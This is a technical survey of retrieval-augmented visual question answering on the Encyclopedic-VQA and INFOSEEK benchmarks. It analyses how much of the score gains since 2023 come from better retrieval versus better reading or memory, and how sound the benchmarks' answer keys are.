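Much smaller models also answer most questions correctly when given the right text. *EchoSight* repeated the test with two open language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, which scored 89.9% and 90.7% with the correct section and about 85% with the whole article.

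PaLI did far worse, even though it also had the photograph. The correct section helped it with some questions. For the church destroyed in 1944, it changed its answer from December to May, the correct month. But it still missed more than half of the questions when given the section containing the answer. Mensink and colleagues conclude that a system needs a strong language model to extract facts from ordinary prose.

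PaLI scored 48.8% when given the correct section. PaLM, the stronger reader, happened to get the same score with sections found through Lens, even though that search failed more than half the time.

### Finding the page with Google Lens

Given a photograph, Lens returns similar pictures from the web and a prediction of what the photograph shows. The researchers matched that prediction to an article in the knowledge base. They then gave PaLM one section at a time, asked whether it contained the answer, and kept every section PaLM accepted, usually only one. If Lens named no entity or PaLM accepted no section, the answering model received the question alone.

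This procedure found the correct article for 47.4% of the questions and the correct section for 45.6%. Once the system had the right article, it found the right section about 96% of the time. Nearly all failed searches failed at the first step, matching the photograph to an article.

### Combining search and reading in one formula

A system's accuracy depends on how often it finds the right text and on how well it answers in each case. Let R be the share of questions for which retrieval succeeds. Overall accuracy is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

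accuracy = R × (accuracy when retrieval succeeds) + (1 − R) × (accuracy when retrieval fails)

This is an identity, so it holds for any system. Mensink and colleagues report all the figures needed to check it for PaLM with retrieved sections. PaLM answered 82.3% of questions correctly when the section was right and 20.7% when it was not:

0.456 × 82.3 + 0.544 × 20.7 = 37.5 + 11.3 = 48.8

The second term shows that 11.3 of the 48.8 points, almost a quarter of the correct answers, came without the marked section. Some were presumably guesses. Others may have come from an unmarked passage that states the same fact, since the benchmark marks only one section for each of these questions.

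By the same formula, failed retrieval accounts for 43.1 (0.544 × 79.3) of the 51.2 points that PaLM lost, or 84% of its wrong answers. PaLM had the right section for the other 16% but still answered wrongly.

Raising R by ten points would move a tenth of the questions from the second group to the first:

0.10 × (82.3 − 20.7) ≈ 6.2 points

By comparison, raising PaLM's accuracy by ten points on the questions for which it had the correct section would add only 4.6 points to its overall accuracy, because those questions made up 45.6% of the total.

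The estimate of 6.2 points assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. It could be too high if the questions that Lens missed, perhaps about more obscure places and species, were also harder to answer from the text. The results for whole articles allow a check. When Lens found the right article, PaLM received the same text and prompt as in the oracle condition, and it answered 77.7% correctly. Its oracle score over all questions was 78.4%, so its accuracy on the questions that Lens missed must have been about:

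(78.4 − 0.474 × 77.7) / 0.526 ≈ 79.0%

The missed questions were no harder to answer once PaLM had the article. This supports the estimate of about six points, at least for PaLM and Lens.

The formula also explains why choosing a section helped so little in practice. Giving PaLM the section instead of the whole article added 8.6 points to its score with the oracle, but only 0.8 with Lens. The shorter text raised accuracy after successful retrieval from 77.7% to 82.3%, but that gain applied to fewer than half of the questions, and the selection step slightly lowered R.

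### What else the model receives

Accuracy after a failed search depends on what the model gets instead of the right text. PaLM's accuracy in these cases was 20.7%, close to its 19.7% with no text, so the wrong sections seem to have done little harm overall. This may be partly because PaLM received no text when the search found nothing.

A less selective search can hurt accuracy more. *ReAG* (2025), a paper about filtering retrieved text, gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B every passage from the 20 articles that an image search ranked highest. Compared with answering from memory, the model's accuracy fell from 21.9% to 19.2% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 18.3% to 10.1% on INFOSEEK. The right article is often among the first 20, so recall at 20 can be high even when the retrieved text lowers accuracy. When R is based on the first 20 results, "retrieval succeeds" means only that the right text is somewhere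 among them.

Some newer models are less affected by surplus text, although the evidence comes from a different task. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents, comparing answers from the correct pages alone with answers from the top three retrieved pages. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, scores with retrieved pages fell by only 1.9 to 4.2 points when those pages included all the correct ones, but by 35 to 39 points when one was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when every correct page was there. In 87% of such errors by the two Gemini models tested, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

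### Why web image search beat CLIP

Mensink and colleagues also tried a search method from earlier question-answering systems, in which CLIP compares each photograph with the title and description of every article in the knowledge base. This method ranked the correct article first for 3.3% of the questions, compared with 47.4% for Lens.

*EchoSight* helps explain the gap because it also compared the photographs with the pictures in Wikipedia articles. The columns give recall at 1, 5 and 20.

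| Search method | First result | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, photograph to article text | 3.3% | 7.7% | 16.5% |
| CLIP, photograph to Wikipedia pictures | 10.1% | 19.5% | 32.2% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B, photograph to Wikipedia pictures | 13.3% | 31.3% | 48.8% |
| Google Lens | 47.4% | 62.5% | 65.2% |

To match a photograph with the words "*Acacia paradoxa*", CLIP must have learned what that shrub looks like. A VLM has the same recognition problem when it answers from memory. Comparing the photograph with an article's picture avoids this problem, because the system only has to detect that the two look alike and can then take the name from the article. Switching to image comparison roughly tripled the share of correct first results. EVA-CLIP-8B, a larger model trained on more data, improved the results again.

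Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the size of Lens's index. A Wikipedia article may have only a few pictures of a church, none taken from the same side as the test photograph. The web is more likely to have a similar view, often with text that names the building. Identifying landmarks and species is also a typical use of Lens.

*EchoSight* points out that Lens's index could include the test photographs themselves. This is plausible because the landmark collection draws on Wikimedia Commons, a public website. If Lens sometimes found the identical picture, 47.4% overstates how well it would do with a new photograph.

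The formula shows what such different recall means for the answers. If PaLM had received the first article that CLIP found by matching text, and its accuracy in each group had stayed the same as with Lens, it would have scored about 23%:

0.033 × 77.7 + 0.967 × 21.2 ≈ 23.1

That is barely above the 19.7% it scored without search. A knowledge base helps very little if the system can't match the photograph to an entry in it.

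### The same test on INFOSEEK

For INFOSEEK, Chen and colleagues trained a stronger version of CLIP to match a photograph and question with an article's title and main picture. Its first choice was the right entity 22.2% of the time. They then replaced its choices with the true entity to measure how much the answers could improve with better recognition.

| System | Automatic part | Human part |
|---|---|---|
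| PaLI-X, fine-tuned, no knowledge base | 22.1% | 10.8% |
| CLIP, then PaLM answering from memory | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| CLIP, then Fusion-in-Decoder reading the articles | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| True entity, then Fusion-in-Decoder | 52.0% | 45.6% |

Without the oracle, neither pipeline beat PaLI-X on the automatic part, but both did on the human part. Dates and quantities are much more common in the human part, which helps explain the difference. On validation questions about familiar entities, the pipeline that read articles beat PaLI-X on dates (12.3% to 7.7%) and quantities (23.4% to 16.1%), but lost on other text (23.9% to 30.0%).

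Both pipelines used CLIP to recognise the entity, so their results also allow a comparison between reading the answer in retrieved passages, as Fusion-in-Decoder does, and recalling it from training, as PaLM does. Fusion-in-Decoder has under a billion parameters and PaLM has 540 billion, yet Fusion-in-Decoder came within a point of PaLM on the automatic part and beat it by three points on the human part, where its lead was largest on dates (21.5% to 14.6%). The comparison slightly favours Fusion-in-Decoder, because it received passages from CLIP's first five choices, while PaLM received only the first choice.

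When given the true entity, the reader scored 32.7 points higher on the automatic part and 27.4 points higher on the human part. It also no longer did worse on unseen entities than on unseen questions, so that gap had come from recognising the entities rather than reading about them. On the validation set, the reader scored 23.3% on unseen questions and 19.1% on unseen entities with CLIP, and 52.1% and 53.0% with the true entity.

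The formula doesn't apply neatly to these results. The 22.2% counts only CLIP's first choices, so the right article was in the reader's input more often than that. But dividing the total gain by the improvement in recognition gives an average rate:

(52.0 − 19.3) / (100 − 22.2) ≈ 0.42

Ten more points of entity accuracy would then add about four points on the automatic part, less than the six on Encyclopedic-VQA.

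### Why the right page helps less on INFOSEEK

Even when given the correct entity, the INFOSEEK reader, Fusion-in-Decoder, missed nearly half of the questions. Its small size is part of the reason, but the benchmark also affects the score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.3% on Encyclopedic-VQA but only 41.4% on INFOSEEK when *ReAG* gave it the whole correct article.

One cause is that the articles don't support some of the answers. In their audit, Ma and colleagues found this for about 22% of INFOSEEK and about 1% of Encyclopedic-VQA. A model can get those answers right only by guessing or remembering, so a model that relied only on reading the articles, and read them perfectly, would score about 78% on INFOSEEK.

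INFOSEEK's strict marking is probably another cause. *ReAG* notes that the untrained Qwen model tends to write long answers, which fail an exact match. Training Qwen on the benchmarks also teaches it their style of answer. Together with a filter for irrelevant passages, this training raised its score with the correct article by 18 points on INFOSEEK, to 59.7%, but by only three points on Encyclopedic-VQA. The search agent that Chen, Wu and colleagues trained from the same model reached 62.1% on INFOSEEK with the correct article. Some of the apparently poor reading on INFOSEEK is therefore likely to be a mismatch in the form of the answer.

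### Questions that need two pages

Retrieval helped much less with Encyclopedic-VQA's two-hop questions. With sections found through Lens, PaLM answered 22.8% correctly, GPT-3 18.7% and PaLI 14.7%. PaLM also scored fairly low on questions that require a list, at 33.6%.

Much of the difficulty with two-hop questions comes from the search procedure. For the question about the lion's main competitor for food, Lens can find the lion article, but the system never looks up the spotted hyena article, which has the answer. When PaLM checks the lion article's sections for the answer, it should reject all of them, including the one that names the hyena. The system then answers using the question alone.

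A second search would help, but errors would still build up. Suppose the system finds the first article 47.4% of the time, reads the linking entity correctly 77.7% of the time, always finds the second article by name, and reads that one equally well. It would complete the whole chain for only 29% of the questions:

0.474 × 0.777 × 0.777 ≈ 0.29

*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested repeated searches on 840 Encyclopedic-VQA questions that need at least two steps. A second round of searching raised its system's accuracy from 44.3% to 52.7%. A third raised it to 55.1%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper attributes 62% of the errors on such questions to cases like the lion's, where the system needs the first answer before it can search for the second.

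### What an oracle result proves

A model with a high oracle score can usually answer correctly when given the right text, but it may not be able to answer without it. PaLM scored 87.0% with the text and 19.7% without it.

An oracle score doesn't measure whether the model can find the right page, because the experimenter supplies it. Giving the INFOSEEK reader the true entity more than doubled its score without any change to the reader. Oracle scores are therefore useful for deciding what to improve, but they are poor predictions of how well the system would do for someone with only a photograph.

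Oracle tests always supply the correct article, so they also don't measure whether a model can recognize a wrong one. For example, a model given a photograph of Point Reyes and the article on Point Sur would have to notice that the article describes a different lighthouse to avoid a false answer.

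## Do higher scores since 2023 reflect better knowledge or better retrieval?

On Encyclopedic-VQA, higher scores mostly reflect better retrieval. On INFOSEEK, retrieval has improved too, but much of the gain comes from training models to answer in the form the benchmark accepts. Newer models also store slightly more knowledge than those of 2023, which accounts for a few points at most. The best systems discussed here score about 56% on Encyclopedic-VQA's single-hop questions and 50% on INFOSEEK's validation set. Similar models without retrieval score roughly 20% on either benchmark.

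### From photograph to answer in five steps

The system in *UniHEAR*, which has the same name as the paper, works in much the same way as other current ones:

1. Encode the photograph. An image encoder, EVA-CLIP-8B, turns the photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures.
2. Search the knowledge base. The system compares this vector with those of the articles' pictures and, separately, of their summaries. It keeps the 20 closest articles from each search.
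3. Rerank the articles. A much smaller model compares the photograph and question with each candidate's picture and sections, then puts the candidates in a new order.
4. Filter the text. The system keeps five sections from the first article, four from the second and so on down to one from the fifth, which makes 15.
5. Answer. A VLM such as Qwen3-VL-8B receives the photograph, the question and the sections. Its prompt tells it to use its own knowledge if the text lacks the answer.

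Comparing the photograph with other pictures confuses things that look alike, while comparing it with summaries tends to find the right kind of thing but the wrong example of it. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the right article is among the first 20 results for 48.8% of questions with picture search, 58.7% with summary search and about 70% with both.

The reranker then has to pick the right article from up to 40 candidates. In one example, the photograph shows an open meadow, and both searches return landscapes. The question is about an animal's lifespan, and because the reranker uses the question, it moves the article on the right animal to the top.

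The reranker also uses each candidate's rank in the two searches. If an article's picture has already matched the photograph, comparing the pictures again adds little, so the reranker can give more weight to the text. Adding the ranks raised recall at 1 from 42.8% to 46.7%, and adding the original search scores raised it to 49.5%. But the scores sometimes make the ranking worse. In one case, the summary search had the right article in eighth place, but a high-scoring wrong match from the picture search pushed it down to twentieth.

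### How the main systems differ

EchoSight (2024) searches only the articles' pictures. A trained reranker then picks one section, and a language model answers from that section. The reranker raised recall at 1 on Encyclopedic-VQA from 13.3% to 36.5%.

According to Ma and colleagues, ReflectiVA and Wiki-PRF, both from 2025, train the answering model to filter retrieved material as well as answer. ReflectiVA's model uses special markers to label each retrieved section as relevant or not, then answers from all the relevant ones. Wiki-PRF, which some papers call VLM-PRF, uses reinforcement learning to teach a VLM to search several times and filter the results. It has tools for captioning the photograph and locating objects in it.

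IBA, the method in *Ground Then Rank*, needs no training. A vision-language model chooses the entity from a short list of candidate names, and an existing text reranker then selects the section.

WikiSeeker, by Zhu and colleagues, adds one VLM before the search and another after it. The first, the Refiner, rewrites the question. For example, it expands "What is the street address of this facility?" into a query that names the Roue de Paris, the Ferris wheel in the photograph. The researchers trained it by running each query and rewarding it according to the rank of the correct article. The reward was 4 points for a place in the top five, less for lower places, and minus 2.5 if the article was not in the top 200. The second VLM, the Inspector, checks whether the retrieved section fits the picture and contains the answer. If it does both, a text-only language model answers from the section;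 otherwise, the Inspector answers the question itself.

Mao and colleagues' system, MaS-VQA, uses EchoSight's retriever but changes the steps after retrieval. MaS-VQA blanks out parts of the photograph that seem irrelevant, picks out useful phrases from the text, and has a VLM write a few sentences of background before answering.

Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a search agent called DBAgent. At each turn, it can search by image, search by text, write a caption to help with the next query, or answer.

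| System | Answering model trained on the benchmark? | Encyclopedic-VQA: recall at 1, score | INFOSEEK: recall at 1, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoSight | No | 36.5%, 41.8% | 53.2%, 31.3% |
| ReflectiVA | Yes | 15.6%, 35.5% | 56.1%, 40.1% |
| Wiki-PRF | Yes | –, 37.1% | 54.9%, 42.8% |
| IBA | No | 34.7%, 41.9% | 46.7%, 34.5% |
| WikiSeeker | Yes | 44.1%, 55.6% | 67.0%, 44.7% |
| MaS-VQA | No | –, 42.2% | –, 43.8% |
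| UniHEAR | No | 49.5%, 56.1% | 65.2%, 38.6% |
| DBAgent | Yes | –, 46.0% | –, 48.7% |

The figures for IBA come from Ma and colleagues' rerun, which used a smaller set of INFOSEEK questions. DBAgent reaches 49.9% on INFOSEEK when trained only on examples from that benchmark.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

One system can beat another by finding the right text more often, by reading it better, or by answering better when the search fails. The accuracy formula from the previous section makes it possible to separate these. With R again as the share of successful searches, and a and b as the accuracy after a successful and a failed search, the gain from system 1 to system 2 is:

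gain = (R₂ − R₁) × (ā − b̄) + R̄ × (a₂ − a₁) + (1 − R̄) × (b₂ − b₁)

A bar means the average of the two systems. The three terms are the contributions of recall, reading and answers after a failed search, and they always add up to the full gain.

Few papers publish all three quantities, but Zhu and colleagues give enough to estimate them for WikiSeeker. When they checked the Inspector, they found that the system had the right section for 39.2% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. In a separate experiment, they supplied the right section for a chosen share of questions and a wrong one for the rest. The text-only model Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.5% when it always had the right section. Its overall score in WikiSeeker, without fine-tuning or the Inspector, was 53.0%, which implies that it correctly answered about 26.9% of the questions for which it lacked the right section. We can compare these figures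 with those for the 2023 system in which PaLM read sections found through Google Lens.

| | PaLM with Lens | WikiSeeker with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right section found (R) | 45.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy with it (a) | 82.3% | about 93.5% |
| Accuracy without it (b) | 20.7% | about 26.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.8% | 53.0% |

By the formula, lower recall reduced WikiSeeker's score by 4.1 points, better reading added 4.7, and better answers after failed searches added 3.6. That 3.6-point gain doesn't necessarily reflect better memory, because WikiSeeker often had the right article but not the section marked as the source, and other sections may also state the fact.

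The test sets also differ because WikiSeeker's includes 1,000 questions that require a list. PaLM scored 33.6% on those questions, so it would have scored about 45.6% overall on WikiSeeker's mix. On that mix, the gain is closer to seven points than four, but Mensink and colleagues did not publish the figures needed to break that gain down.

Lens, a commercial search engine, had a recall at 1 for articles of 47.4% in 2023, and UniHEAR now reaches 49.5%. Retrieval has therefore improved only slightly over Lens, though it is far better than with CLIP, which found 3.3% by matching photographs to article text. Researchers can now match Lens using only the benchmark's own knowledge base.

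Chen, Wu and colleagues report that DBAgent was 70.4% accurate when retrieval succeeded and 11.4% accurate when it failed. They do not report these figures separately for each benchmark, and their other results give inconsistent values for recall. The agent's average score of 47.0% implies a recall of about 60%, while a breakdown by type of search gives about 71%. A three-part split would therefore be unreliable. But few of the agent's correct answers come from failed searches, where its accuracy is well below the 20% to 24% that the untrained model gets from memory over all questions. Either the questions with failed searches are harder than average or the wrong text misleads the model.

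Recall figures limit how much of a gain can come from better recall, even when accuracy after successful and failed searches isn't known. Accuracy can't differ by more than 100 points between the two, so the part of a gain due to recall can't exceed the rise in recall. Ma and colleagues' rerun gave every system the same knowledge base and first search. On INFOSEEK, EchoSight had the right article for 46.8% of questions and scored 30.9%, while Wiki-PRF had it for 48.2% and scored 44.9%. Recall can therefore account for at most 1.4 of the 14 points between them.

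The rest must come from reading or from answers after failed searches. No system in these papers scored above 62.1% on INFOSEEK even with the correct article supplied. If Wiki-PRF read that well, it must still have answered about 29% of the remaining questions correctly:

(44.9 − 0.482 × 62.1) / 0.518 ≈ 28.9

That is more than the 21.4% that Qwen2.5-VL scored on the same set from memory. Wiki-PRF may have learned which answers are likely from training on INFOSEEK, or articles on similar entities may have contained the same answer. Wiki-PRF did not keep its advantage on Encyclopedic-VQA, where it had the right article for only 18.0% of questions and scored 31.9%, 8.5 points below EchoSight.

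### Changing one part at a time

A more direct way to find the source of a gain is to change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed. Three of the papers allow such comparisons.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Encyclopedic-VQA | INFOSEEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval → UniHEAR's retrieval | Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1% → 56.1% | 18.9% → 38.6% |
| EchoSight's retrieval → UniHEAR's | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.1% → 56.1% | 30.6% → 38.6% |
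| ReflectiVA's retrieval → UniHEAR's | LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for ReflectiVA | 35.5% → 50.4% | 40.1% → 44.1% |
| Original question → rewritten question | WikiSeeker with fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4% → 53.9% | 31.7% → 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Qwen3-VL-8B | UniHEAR's retrieval | 53.2% → 56.1% | 37.7% → 38.6% |
| InternVL3-8B → Qwen3-VL-8B | MaS-VQA's retrieval | 40.8% → 42.2% | 42.8% → 43.8% |
| Untuned → fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | WikiSeeker's retrieval | 53.0% → 53.9% | 35.5% → 43.5% |

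Better retrieval adds 11 to 15 points on Encyclopedic-VQA, far more than a newer answering model or fine-tuning does. On INFOSEEK, better retrieval adds 4 to 12 points, and fine-tuning one answering model adds 8. INFOSEEK's exact matching probably explains much of this difference between the benchmarks.

The gain from WikiSeeker's rewritten questions on Encyclopedic-VQA is almost exactly what better recall would predict. Recall at 1 rose by 16.1 points, from 28.0% to 44.1%. In the experiment with supplied sections, Qwen2.5-7B was 73.7 points more accurate with the right section than with a wrong one. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of 11.9 points, and the score rose by 11.6.

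Better recall can't explain the whole gain on INFOSEEK. Recall rose by 13.5 points, but if even the best systems answer only 62.1% of questions correctly when given the right article, the rise could account for at most 8.4 of the 11.8 points gained. The rewritten question may also have helped directly, because it gives the entity's name to the answering model, which can't see the photograph.

Scores also depend on how highly the right article is ranked. UniHEAR's ablation adds the system's parts one by one. With the summary search alone and only the top article passed to the answering model, recall at 1 on Encyclopedic-VQA was 19.1% and the score was 28.4%. Using both searches and the reranker raised recall to 49.5% and the score to 51.3%, or about 0.75 points of score per point of recall. Passing on sections from five articles instead of one raised the share of questions with the right article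 from 49.5% to 65.9%, but added only 4.8 points to the score, or about 0.3 per point. The model then has to identify the relevant sections among 15, most of which are about the wrong entities.

MaS-VQA also benefits from reading more than one passage. Its Encyclopedic-VQA score rose from 35.1% with one retrieved passage to 42.2% with five, then fell slightly to 41.8% with seven. Its filters for the picture and text mattered less than the number of passages. Removing the written background while keeping both filters lowered the score by 1.3 points, to 40.9%.

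The order of steps can matter as well as their quality. When Chen, Wu and colleagues made an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B search by image for every question and read the top article, it scored 22.5% on the full Encyclopedic-VQA test set, compared with 20.3% without retrieval. The trained agent scored 45.2%, but training changed how the model wrote queries, how often it searched and how it read the results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from deciding when to search.

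It is also possible to improve how a model uses text without changing the model or the search. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* introduces a method called RMCD, which runs the model separately with each of five retrieved texts and once with none. Before choosing each word, it adds up the model's scores for the possible next words, weighting each run by the relevance of its text:

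weight = 4 − 5 × (1 − relevance / highest relevance)

The most relevant of the five texts gets a weight of 4, and one half as relevant gets 1.5. A text less than a fifth as relevant gets a negative weight, which makes the words it supports less likely to appear in the answer. With BLIP-2, this weighting raised the single-hop score on Encyclopedic-VQA from 35.0% with the top text alone to 39.5%. With the larger InternVL-2.5, it raised the score from 37.5% to 41.4%, but joining the five texts together without weights reached 40.9%, so the stronger model could evidently pick out the relevant information with little help from the weighting.

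### How much of the gain could be better memory?

When a paper compares its new system, running on a 2025 VLM, with an older one running on a 2023 VLM, the new system might score higher because its VLM can answer more questions without retrieval.

With its original language models, from 2023 and 2024, EchoSight scored 41.8% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 31.3% on INFOSEEK. *UniHEAR* reports 41.1% and 30.6% for EchoSight's retrieval with Qwen3-VL-8B, a late-2025 model that also takes the photograph as input. The prompts may differ, but there is no sign that the newer model helped.

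Retrieval also narrows the gap between models with different stored knowledge. Mao and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B beats InternVL3-8B by 3.8 points on Encyclopedic-VQA and 6.0 on INFOSEEK without retrieval, but by only 1.4 and 1.0 points when both models use the MaS-VQA retrieval system. The accuracy formula predicts this, because stored knowledge matters mainly when the search fails.

The same reasoning applies to UniHEAR's 2.9-point gain on Encyclopedic-VQA from switching to Qwen3-VL-8B. When answering from memory, the new model scores 2.1 points higher than the old one. If that advantage counts only for the 34% of questions where the right article is not among the five retrieved, it contributes about 0.7 points. The other 2.2 points would then come from better reading of the retrieved articles.

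Models differ more in how well they use retrieved text than in how well they answer from memory. In the RMCD experiments, LLaVA-1.5 and a small version of BLIP-2 received the same retrieved texts. From memory alone, they scored almost the same on Encyclopedic-VQA, at 13.6% and 13.3%, but with the top text LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.8% and BLIP-2 34.5%.

Seeing the photograph is not much of an advantage at this stage either. When Zhu and colleagues always supplied the right section, the text-only Qwen2.5-7B beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 5.0 points. When they always supplied a wrong one, it trailed by 3.0. At WikiSeeker's actual success rate, the two effects nearly cancel:

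0.392 × 5.0 − 0.608 × 3.0 ≈ 0.1

The Inspector is meant to send each question to the model more likely to answer it correctly. It judged the retrieved section correctly 82.1% of the time and added 1.7 points on Encyclopedic-VQA. Without the rewritten questions it added 3.9 points, presumably because more searches failed, leaving more errors to avoid.

Retrieval can also depend on what the model already knows, which makes knowledge and retrieval harder to separate. To rewrite a question about "this bird" as one about the white-breasted nuthatch, WikiSeeker's VLM must recognise the bird using knowledge stored in its weights. This parametric knowledge is the source of the higher recall. IBA also relies on such knowledge to choose a name from a list, DBAgent to write a text query, and UniHEAR to search written summaries.

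Zhu and colleagues' tests indicate roughly how much the rewriting VLM's existing knowledge contributes. Before reranking, the original questions gave a recall at 1 of 14.6% on Encyclopedic-VQA. Rewriting them with an untrained 7-billion-parameter VLM raised this to 18.8%, and using the smaller VLM trained on search results raised it to 25.5%. Learning to write good queries therefore added more than the untrained model's recognition did. The training used only 7,000 examples per benchmark, too few to teach the appearance of most of the 16,700 entities.

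Knowledge of what things look like has probably helped raise scores since 2023 by improving retrieval. There is much less evidence that better recall of facts such as construction dates has helped.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Papers sometimes give very different scores for the same system. Zhu and colleagues list EchoSight at 41.8% on Encyclopedic-VQA, and Ma and colleagues got 40.4% when they reran it. Two other papers, one by Mao and colleagues and one by Chen, Wu and colleagues, list it at 19.4%. Mao and colleagues mark this figure as not directly comparable because the knowledge bases differ.

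MaS-VQA's apparent progress depends on the figure it is compared with. Its score of 42.2% is almost 23 points above 19.4%, but only about one point above the 41.1% that EchoSight's retrieval reaches with the same answering model in *UniHEAR*. On INFOSEEK, MaS-VQA still leads that version by 13 points, but the paper reports no recall, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the search.

INFOSEEK scores also depend heavily on the size of the knowledge base. DBAgent scored 63.3% with 10,000 articles and 48.7% with 100,000. Most recent papers use 100,000, but the main RMCD experiments used about 1,700, all relevant to the benchmark's questions. RMCD's best INFOSEEK score, 22.9%, therefore comes from a much easier search than the other systems performed.

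Training on the benchmark can change which of two systems scores higher. WikiSeeker leads UniHEAR on INFOSEEK by 44.7% to 38.6%, but only WikiSeeker's answering model was trained on INFOSEEK. When both use an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, UniHEAR leads by 38.6% to 38.2%. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the same change widens UniHEAR's lead from half a point to more than four points.

Most entities in the Encyclopedic-VQA test set also appear in its training set, so a trained reranker may do better on them than it would on new ones. The main results tables combine familiar and new entities, but INFOSEEK separates them. There, DBAgent scored 50.4% on unseen entities and 43.6% on unseen questions about familiar ones, so it had not simply memorised the entities in its training data.

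A different problem is that researchers may use the public INFOSEEK validation set both to adjust a system and to report its score. Zhu and colleagues tried several weights for WikiSeeker's text reranker and kept the one that worked best. The scores at that weight, 53.92% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 43.47% on INFOSEEK, match those in their results table, so they seem to have chosen the weight using the evaluation questions. The effect is probably small, but many of the leads that papers report are also small.

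Adding Encyclopedic-VQA's two-hop questions to the single-hop ones changes the scores of DBAgent and MaS-VQA by less than a point. For InternVL-2.5 with RMCD, the difference is 6.8 points (41.4% versus 34.6%).

Recall figures are also ambiguous, because they usually don't measure whether the system selects the right section of the article. UniHEAR's recall at 1 on Encyclopedic-VQA is 49.5% for articles but 38.2% for sections. IBA finds the right article less often than EchoSight does in Ma and colleagues' rerun (34.7% against 36.4%) but scores higher (41.9% against 40.4%). *Ground Then Rank* attributes IBA's advantage to choosing sections that contain the requested fact. INFOSEEK's automatically generated questions have no marked sections, so researchers can't make the same check directly on them.

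## Are the questions and answer keys sound?

Encyclopedic-VQA's answer key is mostly sound, but the key to INFOSEEK's automatically generated questions has more faults. The main evidence is a 2026 audit in which Ma and colleagues had language models compare the questions and answers with the Wikipedia article on the right entity. The article did not support about 22% of INFOSEEK's answers and 1% of Encyclopedic-VQA's. Many questions in both benchmarks are also loosely worded, and the audit classed 47% of INFOSEEK's and 59% of Encyclopedic-VQA's as ambiguous.

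Ma and colleagues started from 71,335 INFOSEEK questions, the same number that *QKVQA* takes from the validation set. That set contains automatically generated questions, so the figures do not apply to the questions that people wrote.

### Answers that the article does not contain

One INFOSEEK question asks for the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The listed answer, 10 feet, comes from Wikidata, but the Wikipedia article in the knowledge base does not give the elevation. Encyclopedic-VQA rarely has this problem because its answers come from the articles.

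An answer can be true even if the article doesn't support it. The memorial may well stand 10 feet above sea level. If it does, a model that says 200 feet from memory is wrong, whatever the article contains. Missing support is therefore a more serious defect in a test of retrieval than in a test of memory.

Sometimes the article contradicts the key. INFOSEEK lists the mass of a McLaren 12C as 1,302 kg, while the article gives 1,301 kg. Ma and colleagues write that 1,301 would fall outside the accepted range, but under the 10% tolerance that Chen and colleagues describe, any answer from about 1,172 to 1,432 kg passes. In another of the audit's examples, the key is a range of 112 to 158 days and the article gives 131, which also passes. Contradictions like these should not lower a system's score.

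### Why the makers' own checks came out better

The researchers who built the benchmarks also tested their quality, and their results look better for INFOSEEK and worse for Encyclopedic-VQA:

| Part | Who checked | What they checked | Sample | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFOSEEK, automatic | Chen and colleagues | Is the answer in the article? | 200 | 97% |
| INFOSEEK, automatic | Ma and colleagues | Does the article support the answer? | Validation set | About 78% |
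| INFOSEEK, human | Chen and colleagues | Is the answer correct? | 200 | 95% |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | Mensink and colleagues | Do most experts give the same answer? | 100 | 86% |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | Ma and colleagues | Does the article support the answer? | Test set | About 99% |

The gap between 97% and 78% is too large to be chance, because the margin of error on 200 questions is less than three points. A more likely reason is that the two checks used different standards. Chen and colleagues filtered the questions by string matching, which means searching for the answer's words or numbers anywhere in the article. If an article says that a Mexican museum holds a specimen of a lizard but not where the lizard lives, string matching could still accept "Mexico" as the lizard's home. The manual check of 200 questions also tested whether the answer could be found in the article, which is a looser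 standard than whether the article states the fact.

*Lost at the End* (2026), a study of how the order of retrieved passages affects answers, illustrates the limits of string matching. It used a version of INFOSEEK in which a program picked the supporting passages. For each of 240 questions, both passages contained the answer string, yet the paper still warns that they are noisy evidence.

The two groups also read different articles, because Ma and colleagues used the substitute knowledge base from *EchoSight*. Its copies may lack some facts from the original articles. For example, figures such as elevation often appear in an article's information box, which some copies of Wikipedia's text omit.

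The judges could also be wrong. A language model may miss a fact in a long section, or reject an answer that takes a small inference, such as working out the country from the name of a province. The 22% comes from a first pass by one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When Ma and colleagues later added a second judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, and corrected the answers they could, they removed only 18.3% of the questions. They also checked 100 of the removed questions by hand and found that the articles lacked the evidence. This suggests that most of the removals were justified, but it does not show how many bad answers both judges accepted.

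People reading the article can disagree with the key for other reasons. In the Encyclopedic-VQA test by Mensink and colleagues, an expert might have missed the relevant sentence, BEM might have rejected a good answer, or the article might have contained two good answers and a careful reader chose the one that wasn't in the key. These reasons could explain why experts reproduced only 86% of the answers even though the articles supported 99% of them.

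The 95% for INFOSEEK's human part is not directly comparable with that 86%, because experts read the article and then judged whether the recorded answer was correct. They could accept an answer they would have phrased differently or not chosen themselves.

### Questions with more than one good answer

"How big can this plant become?" could be asking about height or spread. If the key gives the height, a model that correctly states the spread gets no marks. Ma and colleagues sorted such questions by what the wording leaves out:

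| What is missing | Example of the problem | INFOSEEK | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place or level of detail | An animal lives in "North America" or "the United States" | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| Attribute | A plant's size means its height or its spread | 17.3% | 21.5% |
| Time | A mating period is a season, a month or an age | 2% | 10% |

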